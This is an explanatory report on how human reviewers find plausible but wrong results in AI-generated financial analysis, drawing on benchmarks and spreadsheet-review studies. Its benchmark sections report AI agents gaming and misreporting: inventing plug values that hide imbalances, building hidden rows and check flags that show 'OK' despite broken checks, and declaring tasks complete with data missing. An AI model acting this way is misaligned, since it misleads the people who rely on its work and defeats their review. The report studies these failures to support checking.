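# Checking AI-generated financial analysis: how human reviewers find plausible but wrong results

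## What AI-generated financial analysis is and who checks it

AI-generated financial analysis consists of figures, financial models, forecasts or commentary about a business that a language model has wholly or mostly drafted. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. An agent is a language model that uses tools such as spreadsheets, databases and code to carry out a task in several steps. Much of this work belongs to financial planning and analysis (FP&A), the part of a finance department that budgets, forecasts and explains results. Executives, directors and lenders use the analysis to decide on prices, hiring and borrowing, but they rarely see the records behind it, so somebody else has to check it first.

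### What a finance department produces

Every month or quarter, FP&A writes a variance report comparing the company's results with its plan. A variance is the gap between an actual figure and its budget or earlier value. For example, a company that budgeted £40,000 for travel and spent £46,000 has a travel variance of £6,000. Managers can do little with that number unless they know the reason for it, so the report also names drivers, the business causes of the gap. The driver here might be a trade fair that the sales team added in May.

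It is often hard to tell what drove a financial result from what merely happened in the same quarter. Lunyakin (2026), in *Auditable by Construction*, a preprint on making AI answers in finance traceable, gives an illustrative case with a variance of 1.84 million in one business unit's operating expenses. The unit's controller, the accountant in charge of its books, attributes the variance to contractors becoming permanent employees faster than planned, and this explanation can be traced to a page of the memo from the quarter's close. Lunyakin's design labels each such link as causal, supporting or only correlational. He has not yet tested the labels, because the public benchmark he used contains no commentary to attach them to.

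A forecast projects the figures into the coming months. It may be built on a three-statement model, a spreadsheet that links the income statement (sales, costs and profit), the balance sheet (what the company owns and owes) and the cash-flow statement. Changing one assumption should change everything that depends on it. For example, if customers start taking 60 days to pay instead of 30, profit stays the same, but the company holds less cash and its customers owe it more. Rudakova (2026), in *Closing the AI Readiness Gap in 2026*, reports from a survey of 475 respondents that fewer than half of organisations integrate the three statements. Finally, the board commentary is a page or two of prose for the directors on how the quarter went and what to expect next.

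### From preparer to reviewer

Before AI, an analyst (the preparer) pulled the figures from the general ledger, the company's master record of its transactions, and built the spreadsheet. The analyst then asked the managers of the sales team or the factory why a number had changed, wrote the commentary and passed the file to a reviewer, usually a finance manager or controller. Some firms call the reviewer a validator.

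A large part of the review was tie-out, which means tracing each figure back to its source record and checking that they agree. If the report listed payroll as £812,000, the reviewer looked for that amount in the ledger's payroll account. Reviewers rarely had time to check every figure with the same care, so they also considered materiality, the size at which an error could change a decision based on the analysis. A £300 error in travel costs would not affect any decision, but a cash balance that was wrong by £300,000 could lead a board to turn down a loan the company needs.

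In a well-run department, at least one person had already asked staff at the factory what happened by the time the draft reached the reviewer. The reviewer could ask that person how they knew.

Language models now do many of the preparer's steps. FSN's *Agentic AI in Finance* (2026), a white paper for finance staff, describes an analyst who asks a copilot, an interactive assistant, why a margin variance was so large. The copilot extracts the detail on volume, price and product mix, writes the explanation and prepares bullet points for the slides. Agents can also act on what they find. *Applying Agentic AI in the Finance Function for Transformative Impact* (2026), by the consultancy BCG, lists uses including refreshing budgets and forecasts, scenario modelling, variance commentary and board reporting.

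It is unclear how many departments work this way. WICPA's *Most midsized companies now use AI for financial planning, survey finds* (2026) reports that 34% of 431 finance leaders said they had fully integrated agents across FP&A. In the survey that Rudakova describes, published about two weeks later, only 15% expected to use agents within six months. Chatterjee (2026), of the software company OneStream, calls adoption "still mostly aspirational". The surveys reached different people, who may well have meant different things by "agent".

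An undated survey of 258 FP&A staff by the software vendor Drivetrain is a better clue to what people use AI for. According to Accounting Today's *FP&A pros anticipate AI-driven headcount reductions*, more of them used AI to write reports and commentary (57%) than for variance analysis (30%) or forecasting (28%). The survey also found that 93% had used public chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generally have access only to what the analyst pastes in or uploads.

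A small finance team can now do a lot of work with AI. CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority* describes Garner Health, a company of nearly 750 employees with four people in accounting and three in FP&A. Its chief financial officer (CFO), Jake Shuster, says the team produces its bank reconciliations, monthly close, reforecast and dashboards with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The analyst in such a team becomes the first person to review a draft the AI wrote.

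People remain responsible for the results of AI-generated analysis. Kenneth Paqvalén, CFO of Aptitude Software, told CFO Upside that if an AI number is wrong, "it's still my name on the financial statements". He distinguishes four uses of AI that need different controls: analysing data, making a recommendation, preparing an accounting entry for a person to approve, and acting alone. Dean Quiambao of the accounting firm Armanino would have different employees configure the AI tools and approve the results. He adds that the approver has to understand the calculation and have access to the information behind it.

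### Why a fluent explanation can lack its facts

A language model asked why distribution costs rose will usually return a tidy paragraph, whether or not it has the information to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this to two stages of training. In the first stage, the model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. This works well for spelling and other regular patterns, but badly for arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday, which nothing else in the text helps to predict. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model can be expected to make up at least 20% of birthdays after this stage.

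In the second stage, developers refine the model. They measure it mostly on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise its score but cannot lower it.

The reason for last quarter's rise in distribution costs is a similar kind of fact to the birthday. It concerns one company, it probably arose after the training ended, and perhaps only the warehouse manager knows it. But the training text contains a lot of commentary that attributes rising distribution costs to fuel. A model that has only the cost figures can write that fuel caused the rise, and the sentence reads the same whether or not it is true. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) likens this kind of output to confabulation, in which patients with certain brain lesions sincerely give coherent but false reasons for what they did.

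Connecting the model to company data helps but doesn't prevent every error. Kalai and colleagues note that searching documents reduces these errors, but that grading still rewards a guess when the search finds no answer. Their theory also excludes errors that can't be judged from the question and answer alone. These are common in finance, where one manager may use "sales" to mean orders taken and another may use it to mean invoices sent.

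Some of the most direct evidence on how AI models answer "why" questions comes from outside finance. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three language models records of college students' sleep, activity and mood and asked them to explain an unusual day. Across 14,922 explanations, the models often described the day correctly but then added a cause, such as stress, that the data did not establish. Richer data reduced this overreach in two of the three datasets and made almost no difference in the third. Telling the models to stay within the evidence cut the average overreach score by roughly 40%. The models were small and much weaker than the best available to finance teams today, so the rates may not carry over. But the task resembles variance commentary, which also involves explaining an unusual number from partial records.

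Stronger models may not solve the problem either, because they also produce more answers that look finished. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Kolli, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that answers business questions using a large online marketplace's data. A fast configuration gave up early on 73% of its runs and a more capable one on none. The capable configuration's 30 answers to finance questions all looked complete and plausible, but 15 drew on a table other than the company's official source, and 27 skipped the breakdown that the company's experts required. In one run, the revenue figures came within about 0.3% of the expected answer, but the agent never split revenue into the number of projects and the revenue per project, which it needed to do to explain the change. The sample was small, with ten questions each run three times at one company, and the paper treats the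 finance results as diagnostic evidence only.

A plausible error is a mistake that looks right on the page and can be found only by comparing it with something outside the page. For example, a report might give the rent as £48,000 when the figure in the lease is £84,000. Even a careful reader would miss the error without checking the lease, because either figure is believable. Anna Tiomina, founder of the firm Blend2Balance, describes another case in *How to Catch AI Errors Before They Become Business Problems* (2026), a collection of cases from the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP). An AI summary of a vendor contract included a clause that was not in the contract, and she found the error only by going back to the original.

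Such experiences seem common. Accounting Today's *AI agents managing 25-75% of finance and accounting tasks for many CFOs* reports an undated survey by the vendor Maximor in which 86% of respondents said their teams had encountered inaccurate or invented data at least once while using AI for finance tasks.

### Checking an output is not validating a model

In a bank, "validation" usually means testing a model rather than reviewing a draft. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. A typical example is a formula that predicts how many borrowers will default. Validators check whether the model performs as expected and where its limits lie. They examine its design and assumptions,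 compare its estimates with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. They generally start before anyone uses the model.

Checking an output is narrower than validating a model, because the reviewer only needs to find out whether one particular result, such as this quarter's variance report, is right. Even if a bank has thoroughly validated its default model, the results can be wrong because an analyst fed it last year's loan file. A language model that nobody has validated can also draft a correct report. Knowing that a tool gets 95% of such reports right would help a reviewer decide how closely to check, but they still wouldn't know whether the payroll figure in front of them is one of the mistakes.

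The guidance would not cover most FP&A drafts. It is not binding, it mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and its definition of a model excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to work out its own controls. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the regulators were planning a request for information on these systems. The Federal Reserve uses "materiality" to describe how much a bank's decisions depend on a model and what the model is for, while finance departments use it to describe the size of an error.

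The guidance's idea of "effective challenge" does apply well to AI drafts. To give this kind of criticism, a reviewer needs the expertise to see a problem, enough independence to say so, and enough standing to get it changed.

### The pump maker's quarter

A fictional company makes industrial pumps. Its budgeted and actual results for the quarter were as follows, where gross profit is revenue less the cost of the pumps sold.

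| | Budget | Actual |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pumps sold | 10,000 | 10,800 |
| Price per pump | £500 | £475 |
| Cost per pump | £300 | £310 |
| Revenue | £5.000m | £5.130m |
| Cost of pumps sold | £3.000m | £3.348m |
| Gross profit | £2.000m | £1.782m |

An analyst uploads the results to an AI system and asks for a short commentary for the board, with an outlook for the next quarter. The directors will use it when they settle prices and production. The draft reads:

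> Revenue for the quarter was £5.13m, 2.6% ahead of budget, because strong demand and firm pricing lifted sales. Gross profit was £1.782m against a budget of £2.000m, because material inflation cut the margin. We expect volume to grow another 8% next quarter, to 11,664 pumps.

The analyst reads the AI-generated analysis, fixes the font and sends it to the finance manager for review. The finance manager has the ledger, the budget file and the order book, and can call the heads of sales and purchasing.

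## The kinds of error in AI-generated analysis

A reviewer can find some errors just by reading the report, such as two pages that give different figures for revenue. To find a plausible error, the reviewer has to compare the report with something else, such as a record, a formula or what a colleague knows. The table below sorts errors by what a reviewer needs to find them, with invented examples from the pump maker. "The page" means the report as the directors receive it, without the source records or the formulas behind the spreadsheet.

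| Kind of error | Example | What exposes it | Visible on the page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong source, period, unit or entity | The June report gives the cash balance for May | The source record | Rarely |
| Wrong definition of a measure | Revenue includes pumps that customers have ordered but not received | The company's own definition of revenue | Rarely |
| Faulty formula or structure | The total for all regions leaves out the newest one | The formulas in the spreadsheet | Sometimes, if the page shows every region |
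| Fabricated value | Warranty costs of £37,500 have no record behind them | A search for the source | No |
| Unsupported cause | "Strong demand" explains a rise in sales, but nobody knows why customers bought | Staff or records that show the reason | Only if another figure contradicts it |
| Poor professional judgement | The forecast repeats a one-off export order every quarter | Someone who knows the business or accounting practice | Sometimes, to an expert |
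| Omission | The outlook leaves out a loan repayment due next month | A list of what the report should contain | Rarely |

Some mistakes fit two rows. An analyst could count undelivered pumps as revenue by defining revenue wrongly or by taking the figure from the order book instead of the sales ledger.

Most of the evidence on these errors comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks that researchers grade against known answers or written criteria. Grading this way can catch errors that would go unnoticed in an office. But the error rates depend heavily on how hard the tasks are, and many of the tasks below would take an expert a day or more. The benchmarks are therefore a better guide to the kinds of errors AI makes than to how often it would get a monthly variance report wrong.

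### Wrong records and wrong definitions

An agent can use a sound method and still read the wrong record. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a food delivery company in New York, with a year of records that include 81 million orders spread over 235 tables. The researchers gave 14 models 210 tasks, such as forecasting costs, rebuilding finance dashboards and finding fraud. The models saw only the company's records, but the researchers could grade their answers against what had happened in the simulation.

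In one task, the agent has to determine whether the company's discount offers paid off. Some customers received a notification with a coupon, and others received the same notification without one. The agent must compare the two groups separately for members of a paid scheme and for non-members, so it has to work out who was a member when each notification went out.

An analysis that relies on the start and end dates in membership contracts can count customers as members after their benefits have ended. When a bank declines a member's card, the member keeps the benefits for only seven more days, but the contract remains open until the company cancels it weeks later. For example, suppose the bank declines a customer's card on 1 March, a notification goes out on 15 March, and the company cancels the contract on 29 March. According to the contract dates, the customer was a member on 15 March,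 but the billing history shows that the benefits had ended a week earlier.

In 24 of the failed runs, the agent used the contract dates. In seven of those runs, every other figure was correct to within a few dollars. Checking the totals might not expose the error, because moving a customer from one group to the other doesn't change the total number of customers.

Only Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced the correct table. All three reconstructed membership from the billing history and compared the result with the orders that had received a member benefit. GPT-6.1 Sol first used the contract dates, but started over after finding 1,057 orders from supposed members that had received no benefit. Tomitsuka and colleagues acknowledge that their membership scheme rests on weakly grounded assumptions, so the case helps explain how the error arises but not how common it is.

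Sometimes the records don't contain the quantity the manager asked about. In another Argo-Bench task, the agent had to count the location reports that couriers' phones sent each month. The app sent a report every half hour when a courier was idle, but the company stored only the hourly ones. Of 47 completed runs, 46 missed all 12 monthly counts, even though the grader allowed an error of 1%. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted it anyway. Across the dashboard tasks, 67% of the data tables that had the right structure scored zero for their values.

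Published accounts make it easy to use the wrong period, because interim reports often give totals since the start of the year. Suppose a company had sales of £7m in the first half of 2026, £10m in the whole of 2025 and £4m in the first half of 2025. Its sales for the latest twelve months are 7 + 10 − 4 = £13m. Without the subtraction, the answer is £17m, which covers eighteen months but would also look reasonable in a report.

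In *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on calculations like this, using the full financial statements of Chinese listed companies. Their test set has 640 questions, each requiring either one figure or a table of several. The models repeatedly took figures from the neighbouring column, confused a balance on one date with a total for a period, and put items in the wrong category. For instance, "notes payable" in Chinese accounts is usually an interest-free debt to suppliers, so it doesn't belong in a measure of interest-bearing debt, even though the name sounds like borrowing.

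The models did much better when the question included the formula. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 79.6% of single figures right with the formula and 64.9% without it. On tables, its score fell from 70.7% to 38.2% without the formula, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost more than 25 points. The table scores exaggerate how many figures were wrong, because tables averaged nearly eight figures and a single mistake failed the whole table. But the drop matters in practice, since a manager who asks for "free cash flow" rarely attaches a formula.

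A record may also have several versions. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark by the software company Databricks, uses 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins. The Treasury often revised a statistic months or years after first publishing it, and the tables also change units. Given these documents, agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered on average only 34.1% of 133 questions correctly. Converting the pages into a cleaner, structured form improved their results by about 16% in relative terms, so some of the errors came from misreading old, complicated tables rather than choosing the wrong version.

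### Broken formulas and invented values

A spreadsheet that contains a hard-coded number, a typed value where a formula should be, can show the right results until somebody changes an assumption. If the pump maker's gross profit cell contains 1,782,000 instead of a formula that subtracts costs from revenue, the figure is correct at the current price. But if the finance manager tries a price of £460, revenue falls and gross profit stays the same. A reviewer can't see the hard-coded number on a printed page, but can find it by clicking on the cell.

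Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had this problem in tests by Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026). Opus 4.6 produced spreadsheets that looked promising, but most of the key values in them were hard-coded. Their paper, *BankerToolBench*, tested nine models on 100 tasks of the kind junior bankers do, such as valuing a company, modelling a merger or preparing slides for a client. The researchers created the tasks with 502 current and former investment bankers, who took five hours on average to complete one. An AI grader marked the models' files against bankers' criteria, about 150 per task. It agreed with human bankers 88% of the time, roughly as often as the bankers agreed with one another.

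GPT-5.4 scored highest of the nine models but still failed nearly half the criteria. Bankers rated the models' work on a five-point scale from "unusable" to "sendable as-is", and none of it received the top rating. The researchers estimated that GPT-5.4's work needed only light edits on 16% of the tasks.

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer tasks that required finding a real company's data and building a complete financial model. Finance professionals graded ten of these tasks, each done by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a human expert. Both agents often replaced formulas with typed values. One agent built about 88 hidden rows with white text to imitate what Excel's built-in data table does with a single formula. A reviewer could look at every visible cell in that file and still not know how it worked.

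The graders also found fabricated values among otherwise valid results, which made them hard to spot. The agents also invented values to make balance sheets balance. Everything a company owns must equal what it owes plus the owners' share, so if the two sides differ by £40,000, the model contains a mistake. Adding £40,000 to "other assets" makes the totals agree but leaves the mistake in place. Accountants call an unsupported amount like this a plug. It is particularly harmful because it hides the imbalance that would have alerted the reviewer.

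The graders judged six of the ten financial models built by Opus 4.6 to be so flawed that starting again would have been quicker than correcting them. They reached the same conclusion about two of GPT-5.4's models and one of the human experts'.

A spreadsheet's built-in checks can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) introduced MBABench-2.0, a benchmark of 101 tasks in which agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch, and tested 20 agents running on eight AI models. The instructions called for a sheet of checks and a single summary flag on the cover, so that a reader could see at once whether every check had passed.

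In one of these workbooks, by Grok 4.6, the flag counted cells containing "FAIL" and showed "OK" if there were none. But when a check breaks, Excel displays an error such as #VALUE! instead of "FAIL". The flag did not count those errors, so it would have shown "OK" even if every check had stopped working. Poeltl and colleagues found flags that showed "OK" despite broken checks in dozens of workbooks by several agents.

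Other checks worked but could never fail. GPT-6 Astra set each forecast in one model to the average of the past five years, then tested whether the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years. An average always lies in that range, so a reviewer would learn nothing from the check about whether the forecast was sensible.

### Causes, judgement and omissions

These benchmarks concentrate on figures and spreadsheets, so they provide little evidence on how often AI models give the wrong business reason for a result. The study of students' sleep and activity records, described earlier, is more relevant to that question. The pump maker's draft, for example, attributes the fall in gross profit to material inflation. The cost per pump rose by £10, but the price fell by £25, which the draft doesn't mention. The finance manager can spot that omission from the table of results, but needs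 to ask the head of purchasing whether material prices caused the £10 rise.

An agent shows poor professional judgement when the instructions leave a choice open and it chooses differently from how an experienced person would. In one MBABench-2.0 task, agents compared an actual gross profit that included other operating income with a budget that excluded it. Suppose the budget is £2.00m, the actual gross profit is £1.95m, and the company also earns £0.15m in rent from a spare warehouse. If the report includes the rent, the company appears to be £0.10m ahead of budget when it is £0.05m behind. Tracing the gross profit and the rent to the ledger would not reveal the error, because both figures are correct.

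Lau and colleagues describe a similar mistake in a merger model. GPT-5.4 added $75m of expected cost savings to revenue instead of deducting them from expenses. Profit can come out the same either way, so a reviewer who checked only profit might not notice that the combined company's sales were overstated.

Sometimes the agent solves the wrong problem. In one Argo-Bench task, the agent had to decide where to cut $9.6m from the annual budget for courier bonuses. GPT-6 Astra used careful statistics to find where the bonuses bought the fewest hours of courier work, and cut them there. But the company paid the bonuses to avoid more expensive surge pay. In the simulation, the plan lost $86,281, whereas cutting all the bonuses evenly would have saved $0.40m. Claude Opus 5.5 took surge pay into account and saved $3.09m of a possible $3.12m.

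It's debatable how much of this is poor judgement by the model and how much is a poor request. When Tomitsuka and colleagues stated in the task what the bonuses were for and that the company had withheld some of them at random, the average score rose from 18.5 to 61.7 out of 100. Scores also rose in BankerToolBench when bankers added background knowledge that they wouldn't normally spell out for a colleague. A finance team could prevent some errors by writing down what its staff take for granted, although it may not realise what it has left out.

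People also make errors of judgement. Krumdick and colleagues found that human experts built sound, well-organised spreadsheets but sometimes relied on simplistic assumptions, such as holding a cost at a fixed percentage of sales or using a short historical average despite a visible trend. The experts scored 77.2% on average, against 70.9% for GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 scored higher on three of the ten tasks. The AI's drafts took about an hour, and the experts' drafts took about 18 hours.

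An omission can happen because an agent gives up. In one BankerToolBench run, GPT-5.4 requested the same company filing more than ten times and got the same message each time that it was unavailable. The agent didn't follow the message's suggestion to list the available filings, and it declared the task complete with data missing. If the finished report doesn't mention the gap, a reviewer can find it only by knowing what the report should contain.

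Forecasts often understate their uncertainty. In Argo-Bench, models had to give a range that would contain the true value 80% of the time. Across 4,553 forecast series, their ranges contained it only 44.8% of the time. A director can't tell that a single range is too narrow without a record of earlier forecasts and what happened afterwards.

### Which causes are most common

Lau and colleagues classified the steps at which GPT-5.4 went wrong in the banking tasks. They attributed 41% of the failures to faulty code or formulas, 27% to reasoning, 18% to abandoning the search for data and 13% to fabricated or ungrounded figures. The classification covers only one of the nine models, and it describes the agent's working process, so it doesn't show how many errors of each kind remained in the finished files.

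MBABench-2.0 comes closer to the errors a reviewer would face, because Poeltl and colleagues examined every finished workbook that gave a wrong answer. An attempt counted as wrong if it missed even one of the task's questions. They identified five main causes:

| Main cause | Share of wrong attempts | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary twice a month |
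| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while an agreed credit line sat unused |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Mistake in building the model | 11% | Including 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| Missing sense check | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

Misreading an instruction can cause several of the errors in the first table, including using the wrong period or definition. In the benchmark's task on a ten-year daily forecast, one question was how much cash had come in from shareholders over a period. The correct answer was $26.4m, but seven agents gave $933.6m, the balance of the shareholders' capital. A reviewer who traced that number back to the spreadsheet would find it there, so they would also have to reread the question to realise that it was the wrong figure.

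Only one agent, running on Claude Fable 5.1, answered all 130 questions in that task correctly. It still didn't pass, because it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon, and its spreadsheet model broke when someone changed the inputs substantially. The best agent in the benchmark passed 16% of the tasks. A pass also required good structure, documentation and formatting, so a workbook could fail with every answer right. On accuracy alone, the best agent got every answer right in 59% of the tasks rated medium or harder, and in 45% of the hardest group.

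### Do better models leave harder errors?

Some of this evidence is out of date. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the strongest models in the studies from spring 2026, and by September their developers had released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The scores below can't show a trend because the studies used different tasks and grading methods.

| Study | Date in 2026 | Leading models tested | Main result |
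|---|---|---|---|
| *OfficeQA Pro* | March | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% of questions right on average |
| Lau and colleagues | April | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No work rated ready to send |
| Krumdick and colleagues | April | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | Best model 70.9%, human experts 77.2% |
| Tong and colleagues | July | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best model 38.9% of tables right without formulas |
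| Tomitsuka and colleagues | October | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 | Best model solved 34.8% of tasks |
| Poeltl and colleagues | October | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 | Best agent passed 16% of tasks |

Comparisons within one study are more informative, and they mostly show newer models making fewer errors. In Argo-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 17.3 points and its successor, Sonnet 5.5, averaged 51.8. GPT-6 Sol scored 36.8 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 49.5. But in BankerToolBench, Claude Opus 4.6 was hardly better than Opus 4.5, partly because both hard-coded values in their spreadsheets.

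The best evidence on whether errors become harder to find as models make fewer of them comes from Poeltl and colleagues, who compared 12 agents running on Claude and GPT models with eight weaker agents running on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen. Among the stronger agents' wrong attempts, 85% came from misreading or poor judgement and 13% from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For the weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%.

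Misreading and poor judgement can account for a larger share of errors without becoming more frequent. Suppose weaker agents produce 100 wrong workbooks, 52 because of misreading or poor judgement and 47 because of faults in building or delivery. If stronger agents attempt the same tasks and also produce 52 wrong workbooks through misreading or poor judgement, and these make up 85% of their wrong workbooks, the total would be about 61, and only about eight would have faults in building or delivery. This fits the paper's finding that stronger agents make far fewer building and delivery errors but no fewer errors of reading or judgement.

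Weaker agents may make more errors of reading and judgement than that finding suggests. Judging by the percentages, the researchers seem to have assigned each wrong attempt to one main cause. If a weak agent misread the instructions and then left the answer cells blank, its misreading may not have been counted.

The cause of an error also doesn't always indicate how hard it is to find. Anyone can see a blank cell, but a reviewer could easily overlook a missing loan payment, which is a building error. Some errors of judgement would be obvious to an experienced controller. Poeltl and colleagues didn't test how many of the errors human reviewers would catch.

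Argo-Bench suggests that better models can also make fewer of the difficult errors. The three models that solved the membership task were among the top four overall, and the top scorer, Opus 5.5, also found the purpose of the courier bonuses. But a model that avoids one difficult error can still make another. GPT-6 Astra solved the membership task but failed the bonus task.

It is therefore plausible that better models make fewer errors but that a larger share of those errors are hard to find. MBABench-2.0 supports this for building spreadsheets. The evidence is weaker for variance commentary, although the small marketplace test described earlier also supports it. The absence of blank cells and error messages in a workbook is becoming weaker evidence that the analysis is right.

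## How many errors reviewers find, and why they miss the rest

People who check financial documents and spreadsheets in experiments usually find about half of the errors. The detection rate is the share of errors that a reviewer finds. An escaped error is one that is still there when the analysis reaches the directors. Researchers can calculate a detection rate only if they know how many errors a document contains, so they often plant errors themselves, which are called seeded errors.

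### Detection rates in financial documents

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinED-Bench, a benchmark of 973 financial documents, mostly Chinese, with 4,123 errors. The documents include research reports, tender announcements, insurance contracts and prospectuses. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote most of the errors based on examples from finance experts, and five experts then removed unsuitable errors.

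General errors, such as a date of 31 April or a missing number, can be spotted without financial knowledge. Domain errors include wrong financial terms or units. Reasoning errors are contradictions and miscalculations, such as when the text gives passenger growth as 10.9% but the table below it gives 5.7%.

Two second-year finance students reviewed 100 of the documents, chosen at random. The table shows their average results beside GPT-4o's. Precision is the share of a reviewer's flags that are real errors.

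| Kind of error | Students: errors found | Students: precision | GPT-4o: errors found | GPT-4o: precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General | 61% | 83% | 79% | 39% |
| Domain | 45% | 85% | 52% | 43% |
| Reasoning | 44% | 85% | 57% | 28% |

GPT-4o found more errors than the students but raised far more false alarms. For every 100 reasoning errors, the students would find 44 and wrongly flag about eight correct passages, while GPT-4o would find 57 and wrongly flag about 144. These model scores are out of date, since He et al. ran the GPT tests in May 2025. In a smaller test on 56 English documents, the newer GPT-5 found half the errors, and 57% of its flags were right.

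The students' scores are a rough guide at best, because there were only two students and a controller with 20 years' experience might do better. The scoring was also strict, at least for the models, because a flag counted only if it quoted the right sentence and named the right type of error. A finance manager would still find it useful to know that a figure was wrong, even if the reviewer mislabeled a calculation error as a unit error.

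In another way, the test was easier than reviewing an AI draft. The experts deleted any error that a reader could not infer from the document. He et al. also left out balance sheets and income statements, because checking them often means going back through historical data. The £48,000 rent that should have been £84,000 would have been left out of the benchmark because nothing on the page contradicts it. The students missed about half the errors even though everything they needed to find them was in the document.

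### Detection rates in spreadsheets

Researchers have studied spreadsheet review for much longer. Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. His earlier review, *Thinking is Bad* (2008), put the rate at 50% to 60% for people working alone who looked at every formula, which few finance managers have time to do.

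Detection rates for individual errors vary widely around the average. In a 2004 study by Anderson, which Panko describes, experienced spreadsheet developers reviewed a file with 14 errors. Each of the seven hardest errors was found by fewer than 40% of the developers, and each of the three hardest by fewer than 10%. More than 40% missed even the simplest errors, and nobody found all 14.

Panko gives rough detection rates by type of error:

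| Type of error | Example | Detection rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Slip | Typing a wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell | 85% to 99% |
| Formula error | Using the wrong calculation, or writing the right one incorrectly | 40% to 60% |
| Modelling error | Misunderstanding what the spreadsheet should do, or leaving something out | About 0% |

Anderson's results suggest that the detection rate for slips is lower in some spreadsheets. The very low rate for modelling errors makes sense. A reviewer can follow every formula in a cash forecast and still not notice that it has no line for tax, because there is no cell to look at.

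This pattern means that reviewers are likely to catch a smaller share of the best AI agents' errors. The benchmark by Poeltl and colleagues showed that those agents' wrong workbooks come mostly from misread instructions and poor judgement, and many of these errors would count as modelling errors in Panko's table. If a reviewer catches half of the faults in building or delivery and none of the others, the results differ sharply between the two groups of agents in the earlier example. The weaker agents produced 100 wrong workbooks, 47 of them with such faults, so the reviewer would catch about 24 and miss about 76. The stronger agents produced 61, only eight of them with such faults, so the reviewer would catch four and miss 57.

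The company would be better off with the stronger agents, because fewer wrong workbooks would get through. But the reviewer's detection rate would fall from 24% to 7%, even though they worked exactly as before. A manager who noticed only that reviewers were flagging less might conclude that the drafts no longer needed much review.

Panko cites a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which people with more spreadsheet experience inspected files faster but found no more errors. The experiment did not test knowledge of a particular business. Someone who has run the pump maker's accounts for ten years would know that it pays tax in July, which could help them notice the missing line.

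Reviewers also tend to overestimate how many errors they find. Panko attributes this to people remembering the errors they fixed but never learning how many they missed. For example, a controller who has corrected six errors in a report has reason to feel thorough. If four others remain, the controller may never hear about them, because nobody compares last quarter's commentary with what happened. A firm can address this by planting errors in its own reports and counting how many its reviewers catch.

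Some errors stay in the analysis even after a reviewer spots them. Panko separates errors that are easy to prove from "Cassandra" errors, which are hard to prove even once found. A wrong total is easy to prove. But if the pump maker's draft attributes higher sales to "strong demand", the finance manager may doubt it and have no record that disproves it. The board meets the next morning, so the phrase could easily stay in.

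### What a second reviewer adds

If a report contains ten errors and a reviewer finds 60% of them, four remain. A second reviewer who finds 60% of those four leaves 1.6 on average. This calculation assumes that the errors the first reviewer missed are no harder for the second reviewer to find than the others. But if both reviewers miss the same four errors, perhaps because neither calls the warehouse to check the figures, the second review finds nothing new.

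The result is usually somewhere in between, because some errors are harder than others for everyone. Suppose that reviewers find 95% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, and that five of the ten errors are easy and five are hard. The average detection rate is still 60%, and the first reviewer still leaves four errors. But nearly all of those four are hard, so a second reviewer working separately finds only about 1.2 of them and leaves 2.8.

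Panko reports that team inspection can raise the detection rate for spreadsheets to 80%, which would leave two of the ten errors. The improvement came almost entirely from the errors that individuals found hardest. Likewise, the second reviewer in the example above has few easy errors left to find. A second reviewer is therefore more useful if they know something the first doesn't. A sales manager who reads the commentary after the controller may find fewer arithmetic errors, but is more likely to know that the company cut its prices in April.

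### When AI makes experts worse

The experiments described so far measured how well people find errors, but an AI draft can also change how they think about the problem. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested this with 758 BCG consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants at that level. They registered their plan in advance and measured each consultant's performance on a similar task, then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

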